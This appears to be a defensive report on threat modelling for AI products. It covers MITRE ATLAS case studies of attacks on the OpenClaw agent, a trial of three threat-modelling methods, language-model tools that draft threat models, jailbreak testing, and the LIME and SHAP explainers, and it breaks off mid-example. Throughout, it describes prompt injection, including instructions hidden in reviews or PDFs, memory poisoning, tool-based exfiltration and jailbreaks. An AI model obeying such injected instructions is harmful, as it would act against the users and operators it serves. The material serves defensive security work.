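The investigators broke each incident into steps and matched each step to a tactic and a technique. In the January 25 incident, they classed reading credentials from the agent's configuration file as Credential Access. Each incident became a numbered case study. The team combined the attack paths in one graph to see which techniques recurred. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the ones that attackers rely on "chokepoint" techniques. The common ones included prompt injection, invoking the agent's tools and modifying its configuration.

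Choke points are useful because one defence can interrupt several attacks. But a recurring technique is a choke point only if attackers can't easily avoid it. In MITRE's summaries, an unauthorised or hidden prompt plays a part in three of the four incidents, while the one-click attack worked by changing the agent's settings. A perfect filter for prompt injection would probably not have stopped that attack. A developer can test whether a technique is a choke point by removing it from each attack path and seeing which attacks still reach their goal.

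MITRE then listed the mitigations for each technique and the technique's maturity, as a proxy for its likelihood in the real world. It listed the mitigation as "Still Under Investigation" for three techniques, including modifying the agent's configuration, which was one of the most common steps. Most of the other mitigations, like the defences in Microsoft's 2026 guidance, belong in the software around the model, so a team that rents its model can apply them.

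The ranking is based on only four incidents in one product, and researchers were behind all four. MITRE also describes seven new techniques as unique to OpenClaw while reporting that every technique had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere, and these claims seem incompatible. I would treat the ranking as a quick guide for people running OpenClaw in February 2026, and as a suggestion for anyone else.

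### Using ATLAS for a customer-service chatbot

Suppose an online shop runs a chatbot on a hosted language model. The chatbot retrieves help articles and customer reviews, remembers earlier conversations, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends emails. It also uses another company's plug-in to track deliveries. The developers first draw a data flow diagram, since ATLAS does not provide one.

The developers then filter the techniques by access. Customers can type messages and anyone can post a review, but outsiders cannot reach the model's weights or training data through the shop's product. Techniques that need that access go on a list of questions for the supplier. MITRE also tags techniques by platform, with labels such as "Predictive AI", "Generative AI" and "Agentic AI", so the developers can set aside those that apply only to predictive models. Of the rest, they start with the Demonstrated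 and Realized techniques, and check the Feasible ones only for outcomes the shop could not tolerate.

Next they match techniques to components and write down what they will do. The maturity levels and mitigations below come from MITRE's OpenClaw report, and the last column is invented for the shop.

| Component | Technique | Maturity | Mitigation | The shop's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Direct prompt injection | Demonstrated | Restrict tool use on untrusted data | The refund tool accepts only the logged-in customer's orders |
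| Customer reviews | Indirect prompt injection | Demonstrated | Restrict tool use on untrusted data | The chatbot cannot issue a refund while a review is in its prompt |
| Conversation memory | Context poisoning: memory | Demonstrated | Memory hardening | Each saved note records its source and expires after 30 days |
| Email tool | Exfiltration via an agent's tools | Realized | Human approval of agent actions | Staff approve any email to an address that is not on the account |
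| Delivery plug-in | Compromised AI software in the supply chain | Realized | Tool permissions | The plug-in can read tracking numbers and nothing else |

Filling in the last column is most of the work, because someone has to turn a heading such as "memory hardening" into a rule that a developer can build and test. The developers also have to work out how much extra work each rule creates. If the chatbot handles 2,000 conversations a day, 5% end in a refund and each refund takes three minutes to approve, staff would spend five hours a day approving them all. The shop might therefore require approval only for refunds above 50 euros.

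The developers can mark their decisions on the matrix in ATLAS Navigator, MITRE's web app for annotating it. They may also be able to test the defences with code from the Secure AI project. Cunningham and Dotter report that the project's first scenarios emulate prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and that MITRE plans to release the code publicly.

### Accidents and unreported attacks

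The shop's chatbot could do a lot of harm without an attacker, for example by telling hundreds of customers the wrong deadline for returns. ATLAS has no technique for this because it catalogues what adversaries do, whereas Microsoft's 2026 guidance also counts accidents as threats. MITRE accepts reports of accidents through its AI Incident Sharing initiative, but a developer who works only from the ATLAS matrix will miss them.

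The case studies are also a biased sample of attacks. MITRE (2023) bases the catalogue on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. In one case submitted to ATLAS, attackers deceived a foreign tax authority's facial-recognition system, with losses of more than $77 million. Other cases, like the exercise on Microsoft's cloud-resources model, involved no criminals, so CyberDefenders' description of the case studies as "real attacks on real systems" is too strong.

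A criminal attack enters the catalogue only if somebody notices and reports it, and a company that has lost money has reasons to keep quiet. MITRE's incident-sharing scheme anonymises reports, which may make companies more willing to come forward. Researchers tend to study products that they can get access to and that other people care about. A popular open-source agent can therefore be the subject of four new case studies in ten days, while a bank's internal assistant may never have one. The number of case studies for a technique is a poor measure of how common it is, and the absence of similar products from ATLAS doesn't show that a product is safe.

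## Three threat-modelling methods tried on one company's product

Most AI products are ordinary business systems that no security researcher will choose for a case study, so their developers have to find the threats themselves. In July 2026 Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues published a trial of three threat-modelling methods on one such system, owned by a small German firm. They compared the threats each method found and asked the firm's developers what they thought of the methods.

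The system reads e-mails from the firm's customers and writes market reports for them. It uses OpenAI language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the firm does not develop its own models. The data flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Under Microsoft's STRIDE-per-element mapping, an analyst would have to make at least 166 checks to cover the whole diagram, 81 of them for the data flows.

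The researchers analysed only four processes that use language models (elsewhere the paper counts three) and the data flowing in and out of them. These processes read PDF attachments, handle validated e-mails, prepare customer records and write the reports. The narrower scope saved a lot of work, but it left out customer registration and the dashboard where customers see their results.

### How the researchers chose the methods

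In June 2025 the researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, adjusting the search terms until the results included the papers they already knew to be relevant. The final search returned 337 papers. They narrowed these to 137 by reading titles and abstracts, then to eight by reading the full texts. To be included, a paper had to be in English, come from an established venue, start from a system's architecture and deal with threats relevant to generative AI.

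The eight papers describe six methods, two of which have two papers each. Three of the methods are for conventional machine learning and three are for generative AI. The trial used all three generative-AI methods that the search had found. The researchers say they also wanted each method to have a case study, but that only two did, so they relaxed the rule to admit ADMIn. Their own table shows ADMIn with a case study and the AI-as-a-Service framework with only a proof of concept, so the exception was probably for the framework. A search of academic papers would miss guidance that companies publish on their own websites, such as Microsoft's.

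### How each method finds threats

Ericsson researchers wrote *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024) for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, in which operators may offer AI to customers as a service. An analyst draws an ordinary data flow diagram and sorts its parts into four groups of assets: data, model, environment and process. For each group, the framework lists threats under the STRIDE headings and suggests defences. It also includes attacks on models, such as evasion and model inversion, but not prompt injection.

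ADMIn, short for attacks on dataset, model and input, starts from the attacks. Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024), in *ADMIn*, sort nine kinds of attack from the research literature into those three groups:

- Dataset: stealing data or poisoning it.
- Model: corrupting the model, copying it, or working out the rules it enforces.
- Input: prompt injection, denial of service, evasion, and intercepting data on its way to or from the model.

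The analyst then takes a standard chart of how developers build AI software, from gathering requirements to monitoring the deployed model. They delete the steps that don't apply to the product, add any that are missing, and mark the attacks possible at each step. Kumar and colleagues think that, for organisations that use AI software, this method is more suitable than starting from assets. However, most of the chart describes preparing data and training a model, which the supplier does when a firm rents its models.

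Kumar and colleagues tried ADMIn with the developers of two image-recognition products, an app that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals and a pothole detector. The app's developers had published their code and data, so there was nothing to steal, but an attacker could still poison the public photo collection they used for training. The pothole team ruled out interception because it trusted its cloud provider. Neither product accepts text prompts, so the two cases did not test ADMIn's entry for prompt injection. Kumar and colleagues did not compare their results with another method's.

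ThreatFinderAI is a free web tool that von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) describe in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*. The user first names the most important asset and what to protect about it, such as the confidentiality of customer data. They then draw the system using a library of 72 shapes for AI assets, such as prompts and pre-trained models. Each shape has a machine-readable label, so the tool can collect the assets from the drawing and look up the threats to each.

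The tool takes its threats from ATLAS, the AI Exchange (a security guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP) and a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency. It stores them in what its developers call an attack graph, which links threats to types of asset and to stages in a model's life. Unlike MITRE's graph of the OpenClaw incidents, it does not trace an attacker's route through the system. The user keeps the relevant threats, and the tool suggests defences for them.

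### ThreatFinderAI's own tests

ThreatFinderAI is the only one of the three whose developers compared its users' results with an expert threat model. Four specialists in security and data science examined a planned platform for sharing clinical data and found 44 threats by hand. Seven people without security knowledge then watched a video tutorial and modelled the same platform with the tool. The specialists judged that four of the seven had found every relevant threat: both data scientists, one software graduate and a pharmacist with little understanding of AI.

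The test was easier than it sounds, because the tool's list of 96 threats already contained all 44. A participant who drew the system correctly and accepted every suggestion would also have found them all. Von der Assen and colleagues do not report how many irrelevant threats the participants kept, and no comparable group worked without the tool. Participants rated the tool's usability between 45 and 85 out of 100, with an average of 62.

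A second test shows how the tool shortens its lists. A law firm wanted a language model to draft its objection letters and named the confidentiality of customer data as its main concern. The tool found ten assets in the diagram, four of which mattered for confidentiality. The architect picked customer information, and the tool suggested six threats to it. The architect then filtered out those that arise only during model development, which left three. One of these already applied to the firm's existing customer database, so the firm could concentrate on the other two: customer data leaking through the prompt, and sensitive or copyrighted text appearing in a letter.

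The tool can also estimate what such risks might cost. An expert enters a range for the number of incidents and another for the loss per incident, and the tool simulates 100,000 outcomes. The law firm's estimate for lost customers was up to five incidents in ten years, at up to 500,000 Swiss francs each, or 2.5 million francs in all. The tool's "pessimistic" result, which a fifth of the simulated outcomes should exceed, was almost 2.7 million. The pessimistic results for the two other risks also exceeded the product of their upper estimates. The experts did not treat these estimates as absolute limits, but the number of incidents and the loss per incident should rarely both exceed them, so a team should check the calculation before basing a decision on the figures.

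### Coverage of the OWASP Top 10

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared the three methods using the 2025 edition, then the latest, of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of the main security risks in products built on language models. Each method's column shows the number of processes and data flows where it identified a threat in that category. The last column gives the category's rank in the 2026 edition, as reported in SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications*.

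| Category, in 2025 order | What goes wrong | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Text in the input overrides the model's instructions | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | The output reveals personal or confidential data | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 3. Supply chain | An outside model or component is flawed or compromised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
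| 4. Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 5. Improper output handling | Other software uses the output without checking it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 6. Excessive agency | The system has more freedom to act than is safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 7. System prompt leakage | The developer's standing instructions get out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 (as "hidden context exposure") |
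| 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | The searchable store behind document retrieval has flaws | n/a | n/a | n/a | 9 |
| 9. Misinformation | People rely on false output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 10. Unbounded consumption | Excessive requests exhaust the service or run up costs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

ThreatFinderAI and ADMIn each covered four of the nine categories that apply to the firm's system, and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three. ThreatFinderAI raised a threat in 21 places, compared with 18 for ADMIn and 15 for the AI-as-a-Service framework. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues say that ThreatFinderAI provided the broadest support, but it leads only in the number of places where it raised a threat.

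That lead depends partly on how the researchers matched ThreatFinderAI's threats to the elements of the original diagram, since the tool needs its own kind of diagram. For example, they applied a "data ingestion" threat to every incoming data flow.

The difference between three categories and four is also uncertain. The AI-as-a-Service framework covers evasion, which the researchers describe as manipulating outside inputs to change a model's behaviour or bypass its intended logic. This is close to a definition of prompt injection, yet they did not credit the framework with covering prompt injection. They did credit it with covering data poisoning, which it does not name, because they thought ordinary tampering could represent it. If they had treated prompt injection the same way, all three methods would have covered the same four categories.

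Nobody attacked the system or compiled an independent list of its weaknesses, so the table cannot show how many real flaws each method found. A method gets credit for raising the right kind of threat at a given point, even if no attacker could exploit it there.

### The five categories that every method missed

All three methods missed supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage and misinformation. Some of these could matter to the firm. For example, a customer could act on an invented market figure in a report. If the process that reads attachments can also edit customer records, an instruction hidden in a PDF could make it change them.

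Since the trial, excessive agency has risen from sixth place to third in the new edition of OWASP's list. OWASP (2026) says it checked its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, whose agent-security company Zenity supports the project, says in the same announcement that the experts and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency. They agree less on prompt injection, which kept first place despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

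Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues attribute the supply-chain gap to the methods' diagrams. None of the methods has symbols for items such as third-party software libraries, so an analyst has no cue to consider them. A larger threat catalogue would not solve this by itself. ThreatFinderAI already uses ATLAS, which includes supply-chain attacks, but it can only look up threats to assets that appear in the diagram. The researchers suggest generating diagrams partly from the lists of components that software projects already keep.

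The same explanation may hold for misinformation and excessive agency, because an ordinary data flow diagram does not show how much customers trust a report or what a process has permission to do. The trial's narrow scope may partly explain the result for improper output handling, since the researchers did not analyse the dashboard, which is one place where unchecked output could do damage.

A team can fill much of the gap with little effort by using its own diagram to find where each risk on the OWASP list could occur. The list alone would not identify which data flow to protect, so it complements these methods.

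### What the firm's developers thought

Seven members of the development team read a report on the methods, the threats found and the OWASP comparison. They then rated each method on a six-point scale for seven qualities, such as whether it found important threats and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average rating for every quality. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues think this may be due to its automation and its use of outside catalogues.

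The AI-as-a-Service framework scored higher than ADMIn for finding important threats and for raising ones the team would have missed. But when the developers named the most valuable threats, they consistently mentioned prompt injection, which ADMIn had found and the framework had not. One developer called it "a real eye-opener". The framework may have scored higher because its threat descriptions were more detailed, and because ADMIn's section on attacking models was largely irrelevant to a firm that rents them. The ratings therefore seem to reflect how useful the write-ups looked as well as which threats the methods found.

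ADMIn also scored lower than the other two for clear next steps. The researchers say it gives guidance on prioritising and mitigating threats, but its published five-step process includes neither, and Kumar and colleagues leave risk assessment to future work.

The developers were more specific about what would get them to use any of these methods:

- templates or checklists to work from;
- a connection to the ticketing system in which they already track their work, with a clear owner for each threat;
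- a short training session on drawing the system and on threats from generative AI.

None of these requires a better threat catalogue. The last two would also help a team that uses plain STRIDE, and a small firm could arrange all three without buying a tool.

The developers had only read about the methods, so their effort ratings are predictions. The trial covered only one system, and the researchers themselves applied the methods and decided which threats matched which OWASP category. Three of the paper's authors work at CREATUM, a German company, but the paper does not say whether CREATUM supplied the system. The results are useful for spotting gaps that all three methods share, but too limited to rank the methods.

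### Earlier surveys of practitioners

Microsoft's earlier interviews suggest that the team's unfamiliarity with these threats was once typical. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. The figure of 25 in 28 without the right security tools comes from the paper's introduction, but the detailed findings give 22 in 25, because three government bodies did not answer the question satisfactorily. Both shares are close to nine in ten.

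Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Ten used machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Ten organisations said a poisoning attack would hurt them most, and none chose a supply-chain attack. The interviewers called for a shared catalogue of attacks, and eight months later Microsoft and MITRE published the matrix that became ATLAS. The figures date from before that matrix existed, when most companies had no product built on a language model.

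Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) later examined whether the attacks in academic papers are possible against the systems that companies run. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked with AI for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asking whether outsiders could access the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. They then compared the answers with what published attacks require.

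All six attacks studied were possible against some systems, but researchers usually assumed a more powerful attacker than most companies would face. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker alters between 10% and 30% of the training data. Among the respondents, 72% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and fewer than 11% drew between 10% and 30% of it from public sources. An attacker could still reach a company's product indirectly, through a model the company took from someone else. Almost half of the respondents trained such a model further on their own data, so a hidden flaw in the original could carry over.

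Published attacks also tend to assume an unusual number of queries. Of 40 papers on stealing a model, 25 describe attacks that need between 100 and 100,000 queries, a range that only 12% of the respondents allowed. Most of the others who answered allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. Before deciding whether a model-stealing threat is realistic, a product team can write down how many queries one outsider could make and what they would see in return. The German firm's customers can send in documents and read the resulting reports, which is the most common pattern in the survey. The firm can limit how many documents each customer sends.

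Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT. Their percentages therefore describe companies that handle models or training data themselves and may not hold for firms that only rent a language model.

A more recent survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little on that point. It covered 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. With only 12 people, the survey could easily have missed a real effect. If the pattern holds in larger groups, a company can't count on its machine-learning engineers to raise these threats unprompted.

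## Tools that draft threat models with a language model

The German firm's team told Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues that developers want threat modelling to take little effort. Several new tools have a language model write the first draft of the threat model. Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, which covers software in general, for small organisations without security staff. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for products built on AI agents, and *PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes one for privacy threats in AI systems. Each tool produces an orderly list of threats, but none of the three studies shows how many real threats the list misses or how many false ones it contains.

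### From a description to a list of threats

The usual process has four steps. PriMod4AI illustrates the first three well.

1. The team describes the system. For PriMod4AI, someone turns the data flow diagram into text, with a record for each flow that gives its source, destination, type of data, sensitivity and stage in the model's life cycle.
2. The tool looks up relevant knowledge. A small model converts every catalogue entry, and the description of each flow, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the tool can pick the seven entries closest to the flow.
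3. A language model receives the flow's record, the seven entries and instructions about the format. It proposes threats, each with a category, a justification and the catalogue it came from.
4. A person removes the threats that don't apply and adds any that are missing.

For one data flow in a face-authentication system, PriMod4AI proposed that biometric data might travel unencrypted and that an attacker might reconstruct a face from the stored data.

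If retrieval misses the right entry, the language model has to rely on its training. *SMSI* (2026) describes a tool that automates threat modelling for systems that control physical equipment. Its best retrieval method had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.252, about the same as if the first correct entry always came fourth.

### The three tools compared

| | AegisShield | ASTRIDE | PriMod4AI |
|---|---|---|---|
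| Input | Answers to questions about the system, such as its industry, technologies and login methods | An image of an architecture or data flow diagram | A data flow diagram converted to text |
| Knowledge source | ATT&CK, the US National Vulnerability Database and a threat-intelligence feed | About 1,200 computer-generated training examples | One catalogue of general privacy threats and one of attacks on models |
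| Models | GPT-4o | Three vision-language models, with gpt-oss to merge their answers | gpt-oss or Llama 3.1 |
| Categories | STRIDE | STRIDE plus attacks on AI agents | Seven privacy categories plus attacks on models |
| Tested on | 15 published case studies | Example diagrams | A face-authentication system and a self-driving system |
| Reference list | 243 threats written by experts | None | Another tool's output, filtered by an analyst |
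| Main result | At least one close match in 397 of 450 runs | No accuracy figure | 77.5% to 85.2% of the other tool's findings reproduced |

AegisShield always writes 18 threats, three for each STRIDE class. It then searches ATT&CK by keyword for up to 25 techniques per threat, and GPT-4o picks one. Grofsky leaves AI-specific risks to future work, so developers of an AI product would still need ATLAS or something similar.

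ASTRIDE's extra class covers prompt injection, context poisoning (planting false material in an agent's memory or context), unsafe tool use and interference with the agent's reasoning. STRIDE can accommodate some of these, but a separate class requires the analyst to consider them. Unsafe tool use is close to excessive agency, which all three methods missed in the trial at the German firm. Bandara and colleagues describe no catalogue lookup, so ASTRIDE would presumably need retraining to keep up with new attacks.

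PriMod4AI takes its general threat categories from LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE. The categories are linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. Savaliya and colleagues added model inversion, membership inference and similar attacks from about 30 sources. PriMod4AI labels each threat with a life-cycle stage, so a team can pick out the ones to raise with its supplier.

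### Precision and recall

Suppose experts examine the online shop's chatbot and agree on 20 real threats. A tool proposes 30 threats, 12 of which are on the experts' list.

- Precision is the share of proposed threats that are real: 12 out of 30, or 40%.
- Recall is the share of real threats that the tool proposed: 12 out of 20, or 60%.

The developers have to reject 18 false threats, and they never see eight real ones. People soon notice the time wasted by low precision, but they may not notice low recall until somebody attacks.

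It is easy to raise either precision or recall alone. A tool that proposed every ATLAS technique for every component would have high recall but very low precision, and one that proposed only a single obvious prompt injection would have 100% precision but 5% recall.

Precision and recall also depend on the reference list. If five of the 18 "false" threats are real threats that the experts overlooked, precision rises to 17 out of 30 (57%) and recall to 17 out of 25 (68%).

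### Similarity to expert threats

Grofsky ran AegisShield 30 times on each of the 15 case studies. A language model compared each threat AegisShield generated with every expert threat in the same STRIDE class and scored how similar their meanings were, with 1 for identical. A run passed if any pair scored at least 0.7. The average score was 0.51, but the pass rate was significantly above 50% in 14 of the 15 cases.

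This test is very easy to pass. In a case where the experts listed 16 threats, a run could pass with one match and 17 irrelevant threats, which would give precision and recall of about 6%. Fixing the output at 18 threats also limits the scores, because the experts' lists ranged from 10 to 32 threats. If each threat can match only one other, recall is at most 56% on the longest list and precision is at most 56% on the shortest.

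The scores also depend on which model calculates them. Grofsky tried two other models and rejected them because one missed obvious matches and the other gave high scores to unrelated threats. Two similarly worded threats can also get a good score but need different defences, such as "an attacker alters refund requests in transit" and "an attacker alters refund requests in the database".

GPT-4o, the model AegisShield uses, may have seen some of the case studies in training, although Grofsky says AegisShield had no prior exposure to the experts' threats. The case studies are published papers, and OpenAI does not disclose what it trained GPT-4o on.

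AegisShield also assigned an ATT&CK technique to 85.4% of its threats. Grofsky calls this figure mapping accuracy but describes no check that the techniques were correct. In 93 cases the model invented an identifier. A real identifier can also be misleading. In an example from *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), which tests models on threat research, a model gave a technique's correct number but the wrong name.

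### Agreement with other models

Savaliya and colleagues compared PriMod4AI with PILLAR, a tool that uses GPT-4 Turbo to find LINDDUN threats. They say that PILLAR's output is not ground truth, and that no expert reference list exists for the wider set of threats PriMod4AI covers. They defined a finding as one data flow paired with one privacy category, so if both tools reported a data-disclosure threat on the same flow, that counted as a match even if the threats were different.

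Across both systems and both models, PriMod4AI's recall of PILLAR's findings was only 3 to 9 percentage points better than chance. In the face-authentication system, PILLAR flagged 71.4% of all possible pairs, and PriMod4AI with gpt-oss flagged 82.1%. Flagging that many pairs at random would reproduce about 82% of PILLAR's findings, and PriMod4AI reproduced 85.0%. Its precision, calculated from the published figures, was about 74%, compared with 71% for random flagging.

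In a second test, Savaliya and colleagues checked whether gpt-oss and Llama 3.1 reported the same threats. The models agreed on 78% of threats for the face-authentication system and 72% for the self-driving system, counting cases where neither reported a threat as agreement. But the researchers merged threat names that had more than 20% of their words in common, so "model inversion attack" and "model extraction attack" count as the same threat. Both models also used the same retrieved entries, so a poor lookup could lead them to the same mistake.

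ASTRIDE has the least evidence. Bandara and colleagues reserved a sixth of their examples, about 200, for testing, but report no precision or recall on them. They instead show how the models' errors fell during training, with signs of overfitting, and how a few answers changed. One model found only prompt injection in a diagram before training, but also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use afterwards. Without a reference list of the diagram's threats, readers can't tell whether the longer answer is more accurate.

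### Risk scores and attack tests in STRIDE-AI

Once a team has listed threats, it needs to prioritise them and test its defences. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) propose a method for both in *STRIDE-AI*. Their web tool guides a human analyst through checklists and does not use a language model to draft threats.

The analyst rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A likelihood of 5 means that attackers have automated tools and need little skill. An impact of 5 means a catastrophe, such as a leak of personal data. Scores of 20 or more are Critical, 12 to 19 High, 6 to 11 Medium, and 5 or less Low. A catastrophic attack with a likelihood of 1 therefore scores 5 and counts as Low. Microsoft recommended ranking by impact to avoid this outcome. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the ratings rely heavily on the analyst's judgement.

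The method then links threats to testing tools. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox generates deceptive inputs to test for evasion, and Garak sends known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Garak queries the model from outside, so teams that rent their model can also use Garak.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on one chatbot in a sandbox. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each, and 80% of the attempts succeeded. They then stripped markup from retrieved documents and put customers' emails inside tags that marked them as content, and the success rate fell to 15%. The fixes worked on these attacks, but the drop isn't evidence that the method found all the important threats, or that it found any that plain STRIDE would have missed.

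The name can cause confusion because Mauri and Damiani published an unrelated framework called STRIDE-AI in 2021, for finding vulnerabilities in machine-learning assets such as datasets. Bandara and colleagues cite the 2021 paper but credit it to "Zhou et al." in their text.

### Quick drafts and slow reviews

The best argument for these tools is speed. Grofsky reports that AegisShield produces a threat model in under ten minutes and estimates the cost at about $3.60. He compares this with 8 to 40 hours of a security architect's time at $75 an hour, or $600 to $3,000. He didn't time anyone doing the same work by hand, and his estimate for the tool leaves out the review. At ten minutes per threat, reviewing AegisShield's 18 threats would take three hours. *SMSI* also claims to replace days of expert analysis, provided that human analysts review the results.

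A small team might otherwise have no threat model at all, in which case even a draft with 40% precision and 60% recall would help. But a team without security staff is also the least able to spot false or missing threats. Grofsky accepts that users need basic security knowledge to get the most from AegisShield.

Much of the review is checking facts that the model did not have. PriMod4AI's warning about unencrypted data is conditional because its input doesn't include whether the flow is encrypted, so somebody has to find out. Grofsky says AegisShield mostly produced generalised threats, perhaps because the case studies contained few technical details. A long list of generic threats would create the same noise that engineers complain about in rule-based tools.

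A description can also leave out the most important fact. If the shop's developers forget to mention that anyone can post a review, the model is unlikely to suggest an attack through one. *ThreatForest* (2026) presents a tool that reads the product's code repository instead of a description, and rejects threats to components that don't exist. This should catch some omissions and invented components.

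The description could help an attacker, so teams should also consider where a tool sends it. AegisShield sends it to OpenAI and tells users to leave out names and identifying details. PriMod4AI uses open models, which a company with enough computing power can run itself.

### Tests with known answers

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) suggests using applications with known vulnerabilities as a firmer reference than expert opinion. Researchers can count how many of the known flaws a threat model includes, which gives a form of recall. Precision is harder to measure this way, because a threat with no matching flaw may be real but well defended against.

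Other recent tests are less useful to a buyer. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) gave models descriptions of threats and asked for the STRIDE classes, but a model that labels threats correctly may still be poor at finding them. Some answers were empty, used categories that don't exist in STRIDE, or contradicted the model's own explanation. *ThreatForest* uses a panel of language models to score its tool's output, and acknowledges that they may share the tool's blind spots.

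The people who review threat models need testing too. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a planned experiment in which people judge lists that include bogus threats. Some participants get a data flow diagram, and some use a language model. The number of bogus threats they accept would indicate how much protection human review provides.

A product team can run a small version of both tests. The team can take a system whose threats it knows from earlier reviews and bug reports, give the tool only the original description, and count how many of those threats the tool proposes. It can then add a few bogus threats to the tool's list and see whether a colleague rejects them.

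## LIME and SHAP, two widely used explainers

Developers use threat modelling to anticipate what could go wrong. Once a fraud filter blocks a customer's payment, they also need to find out why the model gave that payment a high score. Two of the best-known tools for this are LIME and SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Both produce feature attributions and can do so using only a model's inputs and scores. They can give different attributions for the same prediction, and researchers still disagree about how much that matters.

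### How LIME works

A model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a particular input. LIME fits a small linear model to the black box's behaviour around that input.

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that a person would recognise, each marked 1 for present or 0 for absent. In a text the parts are words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by removing parts at random.
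3. Send every copy to the model and record its score.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that a copy missing one word counts for more than a copy missing twenty.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, using no more than a chosen number of parts.
6. Read the coefficients. A positive one means that the part pushed the score up.

Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

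L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the black box, z is an altered copy and z′ is its list of ones and zeros. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω is a penalty for complexity. In most of their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues ruled out any g with more than about ten parts.

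LIME can expose a bad model that looks good in testing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out test posts. LIME's explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

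"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether people notice when a classifier relies on a misleading cue. The classifier was trained on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Graduate students then saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten of the 27 students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the patches LIME highlighted, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The flaw was deliberate and easy to see in a picture, and the study had no comparison group that looked at the photos for longer without LIME's explanations.

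### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team and the model's score as the winnings. Imagine revealing the features one at a time and noting how much the expected score changes with each. The change can depend on which features came earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For feature i:

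φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that excludes i. The term v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, once v is fixed, only this division satisfies three conditions. The attributions and the baseline score must add up to the model's score, and an absent feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of the other features, its attribution must not fall. Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide the credit in two small examples whose rules the participants knew, and the answers matched SHAP better than they matched competing methods. This is evidence that people find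 the division natural, which supports its plausibility more than its faithfulness.

The proof does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models can't accept a missing value, so SHAP usually substitutes values from background data, such as a sample of past payments, and averages the resulting scores. A SHAP value therefore describes this payment relative to the payments in the background data.

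### One fraud score, explained twice

Suppose a fraud filter computes its score as

0.1 + 0.3 × (new device) + 0.2 × (high amount) + 0.2 × (both)

| New device | High amount | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.4 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 |

The payment to explain has both features, so it scores 0.8. The baseline for SHAP is a payment with neither. There are only two orders to average:

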